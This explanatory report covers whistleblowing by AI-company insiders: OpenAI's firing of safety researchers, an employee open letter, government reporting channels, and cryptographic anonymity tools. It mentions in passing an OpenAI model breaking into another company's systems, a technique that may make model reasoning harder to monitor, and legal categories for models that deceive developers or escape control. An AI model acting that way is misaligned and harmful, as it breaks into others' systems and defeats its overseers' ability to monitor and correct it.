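OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the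 specific violations.

The researchers describe more specific accusations. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. They say the executive's messages appeared among her own, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. They also write that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

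The two sides disagree most about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing them during an investigation without precedent. Outsiders could largely settle this with the policies as they stood at the time and the messages in question, but they have neither. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, sees the firings as a sign that outsiders still hear about an AI company's safety failures only if the company chooses to tell them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face had detected the July intrusion itself, but it is true of events that stay inside a company.

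An anonymous channel would have been little use to these four people in their everyday work. Beiermeister could not advise against a product without her colleagues knowing it was her, and Korbak could not have been METR's contact without a name. Being named also let the three researchers publish a four-page reply, which news organisations presented alongside the company's statement. An employee dismissed over an unsigned warning can't contest the dismissal in public without admitting that she wrote the warning.

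### Pacing the Frontier: 267 signers without a name

Wang had also signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nothing suggests that her signature contributed to her dismissal, and hundreds of her colleagues at OpenAI signed too.

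Signers could keep their names off the public list. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 867 had a name and 267 (24%) had only "Anonymous" and an employer. Anthropic had the most signers with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

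Signing looks fairly safe in hindsight, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies publicly backed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at Meta had less support from their leadership. Their chief scientist signed, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports.

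Almost a quarter of the signers still withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew their employer would support the letter. Others may have worried less about their current employer than about strangers online or a future employer with a different view.

The letter does not explain how the organisers checked that unnamed signers worked where the list says. The organisers did know the real name of at least one signer listed publicly under a screen name. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to print his screen name. thezvi quotes the exchange in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

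In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published We Will Not Be Divided, a letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Its organisers said they verified signatures and allowed signers to stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

Checking that signers work at the company can expose their identities. If an organiser sends a confirmation link to a signer's work address, the employer runs the mail server and can see who received it. A photograph of a staff badge avoids the employer's systems but gives the organiser a name that could leak. Cryptographic proof of employment is meant to remove both problems.

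The share of signers who withhold their names seems to depend on how far the letter puts them at odds with their employer.

| Letter | What staff were asking of their employer | Signers | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | to stop silencing critics | 13 | 6, including 4 of 5 current staff |
| Amazon letter, November 2025 | to change course on AI | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | to refuse the Pentagon's demands | over 450 | about half |
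| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | nothing directly; the request was to the government | 1,134 | 267 |

The figures for We Will Not Be Divided come from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the Amazon letter went to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and warned of "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". Four letters are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in many other ways, including the companies involved and how organisers presented the choice to signers.

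### What a signature adds

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, signed Pacing the Frontier by name in July as one of hundreds of signatories. In September he resigned and posted a letter on X warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

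Using his name doesn't fully explain the effect of Coxon's warning, since his name had also been public in July. He had since quit his job, which suggested that he meant what he wrote. His warning also came two months after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, when lawmakers were more willing to listen. Earlier named warnings from other well-known insiders had not had the same effect.

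But because Coxon signed his warning, journalists could confirm that he had worked on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The speaker of New York's city council could also invite him to testify at a public hearing on 5 October, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported beforehand. An unnamed author could have sent the council a written statement, but members could not have questioned her in public without revealing her identity.

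When employees are expressing an opinion, large numbers can partly make up for missing names. Amazon's unnamed signers got their letter into Fortune, and a journalist is more likely to notice a thousand unnamed employees than one. But more signers don't make it easier to check a factual claim, such as that managers ignored a particular test result, and most of the signers would know nothing about that result. Hunton and Rose's experiment with audit committee members suggests that a missing name also makes a factual claim less credible.

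Collecting many names also affects what a letter can contain. thezvi praises the wording of Pacing the Frontier as close to the strongest that could still attract so many signers, and calls one of its key phrases deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Someone who writes alone, named or anonymous, doesn't need wording that a chief executive will also sign.

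Unsigned disclosures can harm people who had nothing to do with them. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni felt they had to deny being the source. They said they don't know who was, and that the article undermined their efforts to agree limits on such techniques with other companies. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of the leak, but people who have already raised a concern openly are obvious suspects when someone else leaks it.

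### Twelve suspects, then three

An unnamed signer of Pacing the Frontier who worked at Anthropic is hard to identify. thezvi quotes LinkedIn figures that put the company's staff at 5,567, so she could be any of about 5,000 colleagues whose names are not on the list. Her opinion about AI policy does not show which of them she is.

An anonymous warning about a specific event can help a company identify its source, because only some employees knew about the event. Suppose twelve people at a company saw the result of a safety test, and one of them anonymously tells a journalist that the model failed. With no other evidence, the company has a one in twelve chance of guessing who she is. If the article also mentions that the failure came on the third run, which only three people watched, the chance rises to one in three. Yet that detail may be what convinces the journalist that the source is genuine.

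In practice the company won't treat all the suspects alike. Suppose one of the twelve had objected to the test plan in meetings, and her manager thinks this makes her eight times as likely to be the source as any of the others. He would then put the chance that she is the source at 8 in 19, or 42%. If the suspects were narrowed to three, including her, he would put it at 8 in 10. But his estimate is only a hunch, and people who complain openly may have less need to leak. Even if he is right, dismissing her while there are still twelve suspects would more likely than not punish the wrong person.

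Access logs can narrow the list of suspects in the same way. They may show who opened a file, when, and whether they copied or printed it. A second report makes the search easier. If twelve people saw each of two leaked results but only two people saw both, a company that believes one person leaked both has two suspects. A track record makes a pseudonymous insider's screen name more believable, but it also gives her employer more lists of people with access to compare. An outside bug hunter like nightjar mostly avoids this conflict.

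Logs are less useful for showing what someone intended. By Wang's account, a log of the executive's mailbox would show that she had opened a sensitive message, but not that she had mistaken it for one of her own.

Writing style is a weaker clue, but it becomes more useful as the list of suspects gets shorter. An investigator can compare an unsigned letter with each suspect's old emails, looking at spelling, punctuation, sentence length and favourite phrases. Picking one author out of 5,000 this way is unreliable, but with three suspects and a long letter, the investigator only has to find which of the three matches best. The author can make her style harder to identify by keeping the text short, asking a lawyer to write it or asking a chatbot to rewrite it. If she uses her employer's chatbot, she may leave a draft on the company's servers.

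A company can also try to identify a source by giving each person a copy of a document with a slightly different figure or phrase and waiting to see which version appears in the press. A source who describes the document in her own words avoids this trap better than one who hands it over, but her description is weaker evidence.

An anonymous employee can reduce the risk of being identified by giving the recipient more detail than the recipient makes public. A journalist or regulator might need to know about a specific run to believe her, while readers need to know only that the model failed. This stops working if the recipient asks the company for the records of that run. Asking for the records of every run in the past six months would take longer to process but reveal less about the source.

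Members of a small team can also protect one another by reporting together. If six of the twelve jointly send an unsigned warning, the company would have to dismiss all twelve to be sure of removing the six, and it might then have nobody left who knew how to run the test. The drawback is that a random guess would pick one of the six half the time, compared with one time in twelve if a single person had sent the warning.

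## Government channels for AI insiders: the EU, California and New York

An engineer who sees her company skip a safety test can go to a government office instead of a journalist. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Office and New York's attorney general both accept anonymous reports from AI workers and can ask the person reporting follow-up questions. California requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't promise anonymity to staff who report to the state. No usage figures seem to be public for any of these channels.

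| | EU AI Office | California: company channel | California: attorney general | California: emergency services | New York: attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | people with a professional link to an AI provider | staff who handle serious safety risks, possibly others | employees | developers and the public | anyone with inside knowledge |
| Subject | breaches of the AI Act; dangers to health, rights or public trust | catastrophic risks; breaches of the state's AI law | catastrophic risks; breaches of any law | critical safety incidents | breaches of state or federal law |
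| Name required | no | no | not specified | not among the required details | no |
| Who sees the report | three AI Office staff | the company, including its directors | the attorney general, who may pass it on | the agency, which may pass it on | the attorney general's office |
| Follow-up without a name | yes | monthly updates | no set method | no set method | yes |
| Protection from retaliation | EU directive, since 2 August 2026 | state law | state law | state law, for employees who report a breach | general state law |
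| Usage figures | none | none | first due from January 2027 | first due from January 2027 | none |

### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It opened its reporting tool in late November 2025. The European Commission's page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, invites reports from people professionally connected to the companies the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and board members among them. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. A secure inbox lets them answer questions while staying anonymous, much as a case number and passcode do on a corporate hotline.

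Three staff members at the EU AI Office receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and reporting back on its investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports AI insiders who want to raise a concern. It isn't a neutral judge, because it advised the Office on the channel's policies, but it admits it can't verify the protections in practice.

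Members of the public have to use a separate complaints tool, which requires identification and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Separating the two groups makes sense, since a developer can dismiss an employee but not a customer. But the Office may struggle to enforce the separation. A customer who wants to stay anonymous could claim to be an employee, and staff would have little besides her story to judge by.

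Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that an employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise harm someone for a report they had reasonable grounds to believe. If the person is harmed after reporting, the employer must prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report. The directive also protects former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of the report. When the tool launched, Creatives Unite reported in *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) that this legal protection would not start until August 2026. The tool therefore relied mostly on secrecy for its first eight months.

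The protection still has gaps. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Companies don't have to meet those duties until then, so a worker who reports a company for ignoring them may have no protection unless another EU law applies. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a developer uses only internally. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and the Commission found in 2024 that several of those laws needed improvement.

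An engineer in California can use the tool too, but AIWI warns that she won't get the EU's protection from retaliation, because that protection requires an employment contract under EU law. Unless American law covers what she reports, she has to rely on the Office to keep her secret.

### California's three routes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, they must show the reports and their responses to their officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

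The law guarantees this channel only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, says this could mean a small safety team or everyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors aren't covered, although developers often hire them for red-teaming, the deliberate testing of models for failures.

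Staff can also report to the attorney general. Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Any employee may report a breach of the law, including SB 53.

The right to report breaches helps an engineer who sees her company skip a safety test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned that ignoring a safety protocol could be legal, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework included the test, the engineer can report a breach without estimating how many people might die. Otherwise, to report it, she must be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk.

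LawAI points out that the law requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality when an employee reports to the state. The attorney general may pass her report to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list the risk of revealing her identity. It does exempt her report from public records requests, so a journalist couldn't obtain it that way, but a legislator might receive it with her name attached.

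The third route is the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), where developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" reports of critical safety incidents, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These are mostly events in which a model has contributed to death, injury or other serious harm, or has deceived its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A skipped test would not qualify. SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover four details, which do not include the reporter's name. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so an anonymous report from a member of the public may go unread.

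From January 2027, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services must each publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports they received. Even a total could reveal something if it is small. LawAI knew of only two companies that the law covered in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown, but a published count of one employee report could still lead each covered company to look for the employee who made it.

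### New York's portal

New York's attorney general opened an anonymous online portal for whistleblowers of all kinds in October 2019, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). In September 2026, New York urged AI workers to use it. The appeal was open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and named no company, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

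According to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, the reporter has to install Tor, which conceals her internet address. After filing, she receives a code that identifies her complaint, and she can exchange messages with the Attorney General's office without giving her name. In 2019, the office didn't say whether it would report the number of complaints.

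The office wants to hear about conduct in AI development that may break state or federal law, including data security and anti-hacking laws. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Attorney General Letitia James has set up a unit to enforce it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Developers will send their incident reports to a separate office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

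An earlier draft of the RAISE Act banned retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The ban appears to be missing from the revised text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, where none of the ten section headings refers to employees.

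AI workers in New York therefore depend on the state's general whistleblower law. According to LawAI, that law is broader than California's AI whistleblower law because it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk.

### A right not to be punished and a means of not being found

A ban on retaliation helps the engineer only after her employer has identified and harmed her. Under SB 53, she first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This is easier for her than an ordinary lawsuit, where she would have to prove her whole case. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether denying it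 would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

She still has to argue about motive, and an employer can usually offer another explanation, as OpenAI did for the dismissals in early and late 2026. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in about every ten minutes. Having to pay her damages and legal fees is probably a stronger deterrent.

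Anonymity protects an insider before any harm occurs and requires no judge, but once her identity leaks, nobody can make it secret again. LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who sent an internal report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. Restricting the channel to covered employees makes this easier. If 50 of a company's 5,000 staff are covered, the company knows before reading a report that one of those 50 sent it. Opening the channel to all staff would avoid this, but the company would have more reports to check.

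Anonymity can also weaken a later claim of retaliation. To prove that her report contributed to her dismissal, the engineer has to show that the company knew or suspected that she wrote it. The company can reply that the report was unsigned, and if her manager dismissed her because he suspected her, he is unlikely to have written that down.

A record that only the AI worker can produce would help with part of this problem. She could use the code from New York's portal, or a login to the EU inbox, the way a pilot uses NASA's stamped strip. She could keep it private unless she is dismissed, then use it to prove that she filed a report and when, though it wouldn't prove that her employer knew about the report.

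SB 53 lets covered employees use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but its ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a breach or a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the channel, yet have no claim under that ban if the company identifies and punishes her. Such an employee is also the most likely to want a quiet internal conversation before accusing anyone.

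Neither kind of protection helps much if someone prepares carelessly. Koivula and Koch warn that employers may monitor work email and devices, and advise people to research their options on their own equipment. An employer could notice, for example, if someone installed Tor on a company laptop to reach New York's portal. For preserving evidence, a photo taken with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, is generally safer than a screenshot on a work computer.

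### Federal bills and which reports should qualify

Congress had not passed an AI-specific whistleblower law by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compared three proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. Grassley's original bill, like the bill for a federal flaw database, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

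Lawmakers disagree about how serious a danger must be before the law protects someone who reports it. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. SB 53 protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only when the risk is catastrophic. The harm must also come from a single incident of one of three kinds: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

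This would exclude the pharmacy chatbot even if its advice killed hundreds of children, because the deaths would happen one at a time and bad dosage advice is not one of the three kinds of incident. But the advice would probably count as a substantial and specific danger under Grassley's bill.

Sayidali and colleagues favour the broader test. They point out that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. LawAI adds that an engineer can seldom calculate whether a new kind of risk threatens 49 people or 51, so the high threshold may keep her quiet. (Koch, who co-wrote both the article and the guide to the EU directive, founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection.)

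A narrower rule has some merit. LawAI considers it an advantage that SB 53 reserves reports of catastrophic risk for the staff best placed to judge them. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same test result shows a danger, and a broad test protects whichever of them decides to share confidential information. Sharing it with a regulator harms the company less than sharing it with the press. Limiting who may receive a report could therefore be a better safeguard than setting a minimum level of danger. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, while the EU directive does under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger or an authority's failure to respond in time.

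SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks or a company's violations of SB 53 itself, such as misleading the public about its safety measures. The second protection may matter more in practice, because an engineer can document a broken promise more easily than a future disaster. Critics sometimes leave out this protection. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the law protects only people who report catastrophic risk, and Sayidali and colleagues describe it similarly. Other criticisms are stronger. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" to whom a worker may safely report.

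The defence bill amendment would also cover contractors. SB 53 protects a developer's own engineer but not an outside tester the developer hires to attack its model, even though both may see the same failed test.

### Anonymous tips and Beri and Baker's 30 cases

In their March 2026 study of 30 whistleblowers, Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. The EU and New York already run such platforms. The study gives good reason to worry about retaliation, but little evidence that anonymity prevents it or brings in more tips.

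Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. They kept only cases from 1970 onwards and typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one. Someone who tipped off a regulator anonymously, saw the problem fixed and kept their job would probably never appear on these lists.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers on the list, or 13%, sought anonymity. The true share could be much higher, because named cases may be more likely to become famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, half of them anonymously, and 6% of the named cases become famous but only 1% of the anonymous ones do. The list would then contain 30 named whistleblowers and five anonymous ones, so anonymous reporters would make up 14% of the list even though they were half of the people who reported. Even without this bias, four cases out of 30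 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 31%. On corporate hotlines, where reports are counted whether or not they become famous, 55% of reports at the median organisation are anonymous.

Beri and Baker also suggest that distress may have kept some whistleblowers from thinking about anonymity. They base this partly on a general impression of their cases and partly on a study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. The study shows that whistleblowing is stressful, but not that stress led anyone to report under their own name.

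None of the four who sought anonymity was using a government channel. Thomas Tamm spoke to The New York Times, Chelsea Manning leaked to WikiLeaks, Reality Winner leaked to The Intercept, and the source of the Panama Papers went to journalists. Beri and Baker count Manning and Winner as the two who lost their anonymity. Tamm's name also became public, but they leave him out because he had told the reporters that they didn't have to go to jail for him. The failure rate, whether counted as two in four or three in four, has the same bias as the 13%, because exposure itself makes a leaker famous.

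The recommendation therefore rests mainly on the argument that an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. That argument is reasonable, and Beri and Baker claim only that anonymity "could encourage more tipping". Their cases can't test whether it does, because all 30 people came forward, including at least 13 who had feared retaliation. A test would need to include people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. The hospital studies of unsigned error reports come closer to such a test, despite their weaknesses.

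Anonymity doesn't remove a whistleblower's doubt that anyone will act on the tip. Beri and Baker found this doubt in 12 of the 17 cases where they could judge. Fear of retaliation was about as common, appearing in 13 of the 18 cases with enough information. An office that hides a reporter's name but never replies addresses only the fear. If the EU AI Office keeps its promise to report back within three months, that may matter as much to a whistleblower as its secure inbox.

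## Proving standing without giving a name: credentials, ring signatures and escrows

An anonymous message to New York's attorney general can describe a safety test that an AI company skipped, but it doesn't show that the writer works there. Cryptographers and economists have designed four ways to give a recipient part of what a name provides while keeping the name secret. A ring signature proves that the writer belongs to a particular group. An anonymous credential limits each person to one account or a fixed number of reports. An escrow holds a complaint back until somebody else makes a matching one. A garbled survey records some answers that report no problem as complaints, so a recorded complaint doesn't prove that the person made one. People have used versions of all four, though hardly ever to report AI failures.

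### Ring signatures

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a cabinet member, Bob, who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. If Bob adds an ordinary digital signature, the journalist learns his name. If he sends an unsigned message through a service that removes his details, the journalist can't tell whether it came from the cabinet. An older method, the group signature, lets any member sign on a group's behalf. But the other ministers would have to help set it up, and it relies on a manager who can identify signers and might answer to the prime minister.

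A ring signature needs no manager and no help from colleagues. It relies on pairs of keys, which many people already have for other purposes. Anyone can look up a person's public key and use it to turn one number into another, but only the holder of the matching private key can reverse the calculation.

Suppose the engineer who saw her company skip a safety test wants to prove that she is one of three people on her team. In a toy version of the method, she computes a target from the text of her message, say 60, and needs three numbers that add up to it, ignoring any hundreds. She picks a random starting number for each of her two colleagues and applies their public keys, which gives 37 and 85. These add up to 122, or 22 without the hundreds, so her own result must be 38. She uses her private key to find the starting number that gives 38, then publishes all three starting numbers with the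 message.

A reader applies the three public keys, gets 38, 37 and 85, and checks that they add up to 160, or 60 after dropping the hundreds. The reader can't tell which number the engineer worked out backwards. Someone without any of the private keys could only keep guessing starting numbers until the total came out right, which is hopeless when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

Simple addition isn't safe in practice, because Rivest and colleagues found that a forger can sometimes hit the target without any private key. Their method replaces it with a chain of encryptions. For a ring of r people, the signer takes six steps:

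1. She computes a key k from the message, using a public formula.
2. She picks a random value v.
3. For every other member, she picks a random number x and applies that person's public key to get y.
4. She solves the equation E(yᵣ ⊕ E(… ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v)…)) = v for her own y. Here E is encryption with the key k, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits.
5. She uses her private key to turn her own y into x.
6. She publishes the message with everyone's public keys, v and all the x's.

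The chain starts and ends with v, which closes it into a ring. To verify the signature, a reader computes k from the message and each y from the public keys, and checks that the chain returns to v. If anyone changes a word of the message, k changes and the chain no longer returns to v.

Every valid set of x's is equally likely no matter who signed, so even unlimited computing power can't identify the signer. From the signature alone, an employer has at best a one in r chance of guessing right in a ring of r people. The protection against forgery is weaker because it depends on the private keys remaining hard to crack. Someone who cracked them ten years from now could forge new signatures but still couldn't tell who made the old ones. The journalist can't tell either, even if a judge orders her to name her source.

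The engineer chooses the ring. If she lists the twelve people who saw the test, the recipient learns that a witness wrote the report, but her employer has only twelve suspects. A ring of all 5,000 staff hides her better, but the recipient learns only that an employee wrote it. Each extra member adds little computation, although the signature grows with the ring. With keys of a common size (2,048 bits), the signature for a ring of 5,000 would take up about 2.7 megabytes. A large ring doesn't protect her if her report includes something only three people know. The method also makes her colleagues suspects without their consent.

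Rivest and colleagues also describe a way to claim authorship later. Instead of picking her colleagues' numbers at random, the engineer generates them from a secret seed. If her employer dismisses her, she can reveal the seed to prove that she signed the report, much as a pilot shows the FAA her stamped strip. But if the company finds the seed on her laptop, it can also prove that she signed.

A ring with two members works well for confidential reports. If the engineer signs with a ring of herself and a regulator, the regulator knows that she signed the report because it didn't sign it itself. It can't prove this to anyone else, since it could have made the same signature. If the report leaks from the regulator's files, the signature won't prove that she wrote it.

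Everyone in the ring needs a published key. GitHub publishes its users' public keys, so many engineers have one, but those keys don't show who works where. Some newer tools use email instead. A company's mail server typically signs the messages it sends, and an employee can use such a message to prove that she has an address at the company without revealing the address itself.

A member of the ring can still lie, and no one can unmask or block her. Nobody can link two of her signatures, so 20 signed warnings could come from 20 employees or from one. Later variants add a tag that repeats when the same person signs twice. The cryptocurrency Monero, launched in 2014, adopted one of these variants to hide which coin someone was spending while catching anyone who spent a coin twice. No major AI reporting channel appears to accept ring signatures.

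### Anonymous credentials and the limit of one account per person

Bug bounty platforms now ask for passports partly because a banned reporter could return under a new account, as happened at curl. An anonymous credential could keep a banned reporter out without revealing their identity to the platform.

Suppose nightjar, the invented bug hunter, shows her passport to an issuer, perhaps a government office. The issuer confirms that she doesn't already have a credential. Her phone then generates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, much as an official could sign a sheet of paper sealed inside an envelope lined with carbon paper.

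When nightjar opens an account, her phone combines the secret number with the platform's name to compute a tag. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a number the issuer signed. The proof reveals neither the number nor the signature. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same tag and the platform refuses. On another platform she would have a different tag, so the two companies couldn't compare tags to discover that they were dealing with the same person.

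The same method can limit how many reports a person sends. To enforce Bugcrowd's limit of six a week for new accounts, the phone would compute each report's tag from the secret number, the week and a counter, and prove that the counter was between one and six. A seventh report would have to reuse a tag that the platform had already seen. Nightjar could run 30 AI agents and still send only six reports a week, because all the agents would share one credential.

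If each report has a separate tag, the platform can't tell which reports came from the same person. This would protect an insider, because her employer couldn't identify her by comparing who had access to the subject of each report. But the platform also couldn't ban her for a record of bad reports. A bug hunter would probably prefer one lasting tag, which lets her build a reputation.

HackerOne and its contractor Veriff currently know nightjar's legal name. If she used a credential instead, its issuer would know that she had one but not where she used it, and HackerOne would know her only as nightjar. Somebody who stole HackerOne's records would get a list of tags instead of names linked to reports. She would still have to identify herself to whoever paid her bounties.

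The limit holds only if the issuer is honest and careful. A dishonest issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist. If someone loses their phone, a replacement credential with a new secret number would let them open a second account. Refusing to replace it would lock out an honest reporter. Some people will sell their credentials. Neither a credential nor a passport check shows whether a report is true.

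Proof of employment creates a more serious problem if the employer issues the credentials. A company could give credentials to a public relations firm, whose staff could then pose as insiders and contradict a real warning. It could also sign one suspect's credential with a different key from everyone else's, so that her proof would identify her. Requiring the company to publish a single key for all staff would prevent this. The company should also issue credentials to everyone on their first day, because an employee who requests one the week before a warning appears is an obvious suspect.

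Some anonymous credentials are in wide use. Since 2022, iPhones have been able to give websites tokens showing that a visit comes from a genuine device, without revealing whose it is. Sites can accept these tokens instead of a CAPTCHA. But the tokens only show that a device is genuine, and one person can own several devices. A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to issue these credentials.

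### Escrows that wait for a second complaint

Some people would complain about a manager if they knew they weren't the only one. An escrow lets them write the complaint now and keeps it sealed until someone else names the same manager. In 2015 Callisto, an American non-profit, launched an escrow for students who had experienced sexual assault. A student could store a dated account of the assault and choose to release it only if another student named the same attacker.

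An escrow can keep its own staff from reading complaints by splitting the key that unlocks them, a technique that Shamir, a co-inventor of the ring signature, published in 1979. In a simple version, each accused person has a secret line on a graph, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each complaint against that person comes with one point on the line. The point (1, 10) alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. When a second complaint brings the point (2, 13), the escrow can draw the line and find the key, 7.

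Requiring a match makes people more willing to come forward, but a complaint that no one else matches is never passed on. Suppose each witness to a skipped safety test has a 5% chance of reporting it openly and a 20% chance of reporting it through an escrow. If the witnesses decide independently, the chance that the skipped test comes to light depends heavily on the number of witnesses.

| Witnesses | At least one reports openly | At least two use the escrow |
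|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% |
| 12 | 46% | 73% |

In this invented example, an escrow works well for the test that twelve people saw, makes things worse when there were only two witnesses, and would not help with a near miss that had only one. A person can avoid the worst of these problems by setting a date after which her complaint goes ahead anyway, but then she loses the protection she wanted.

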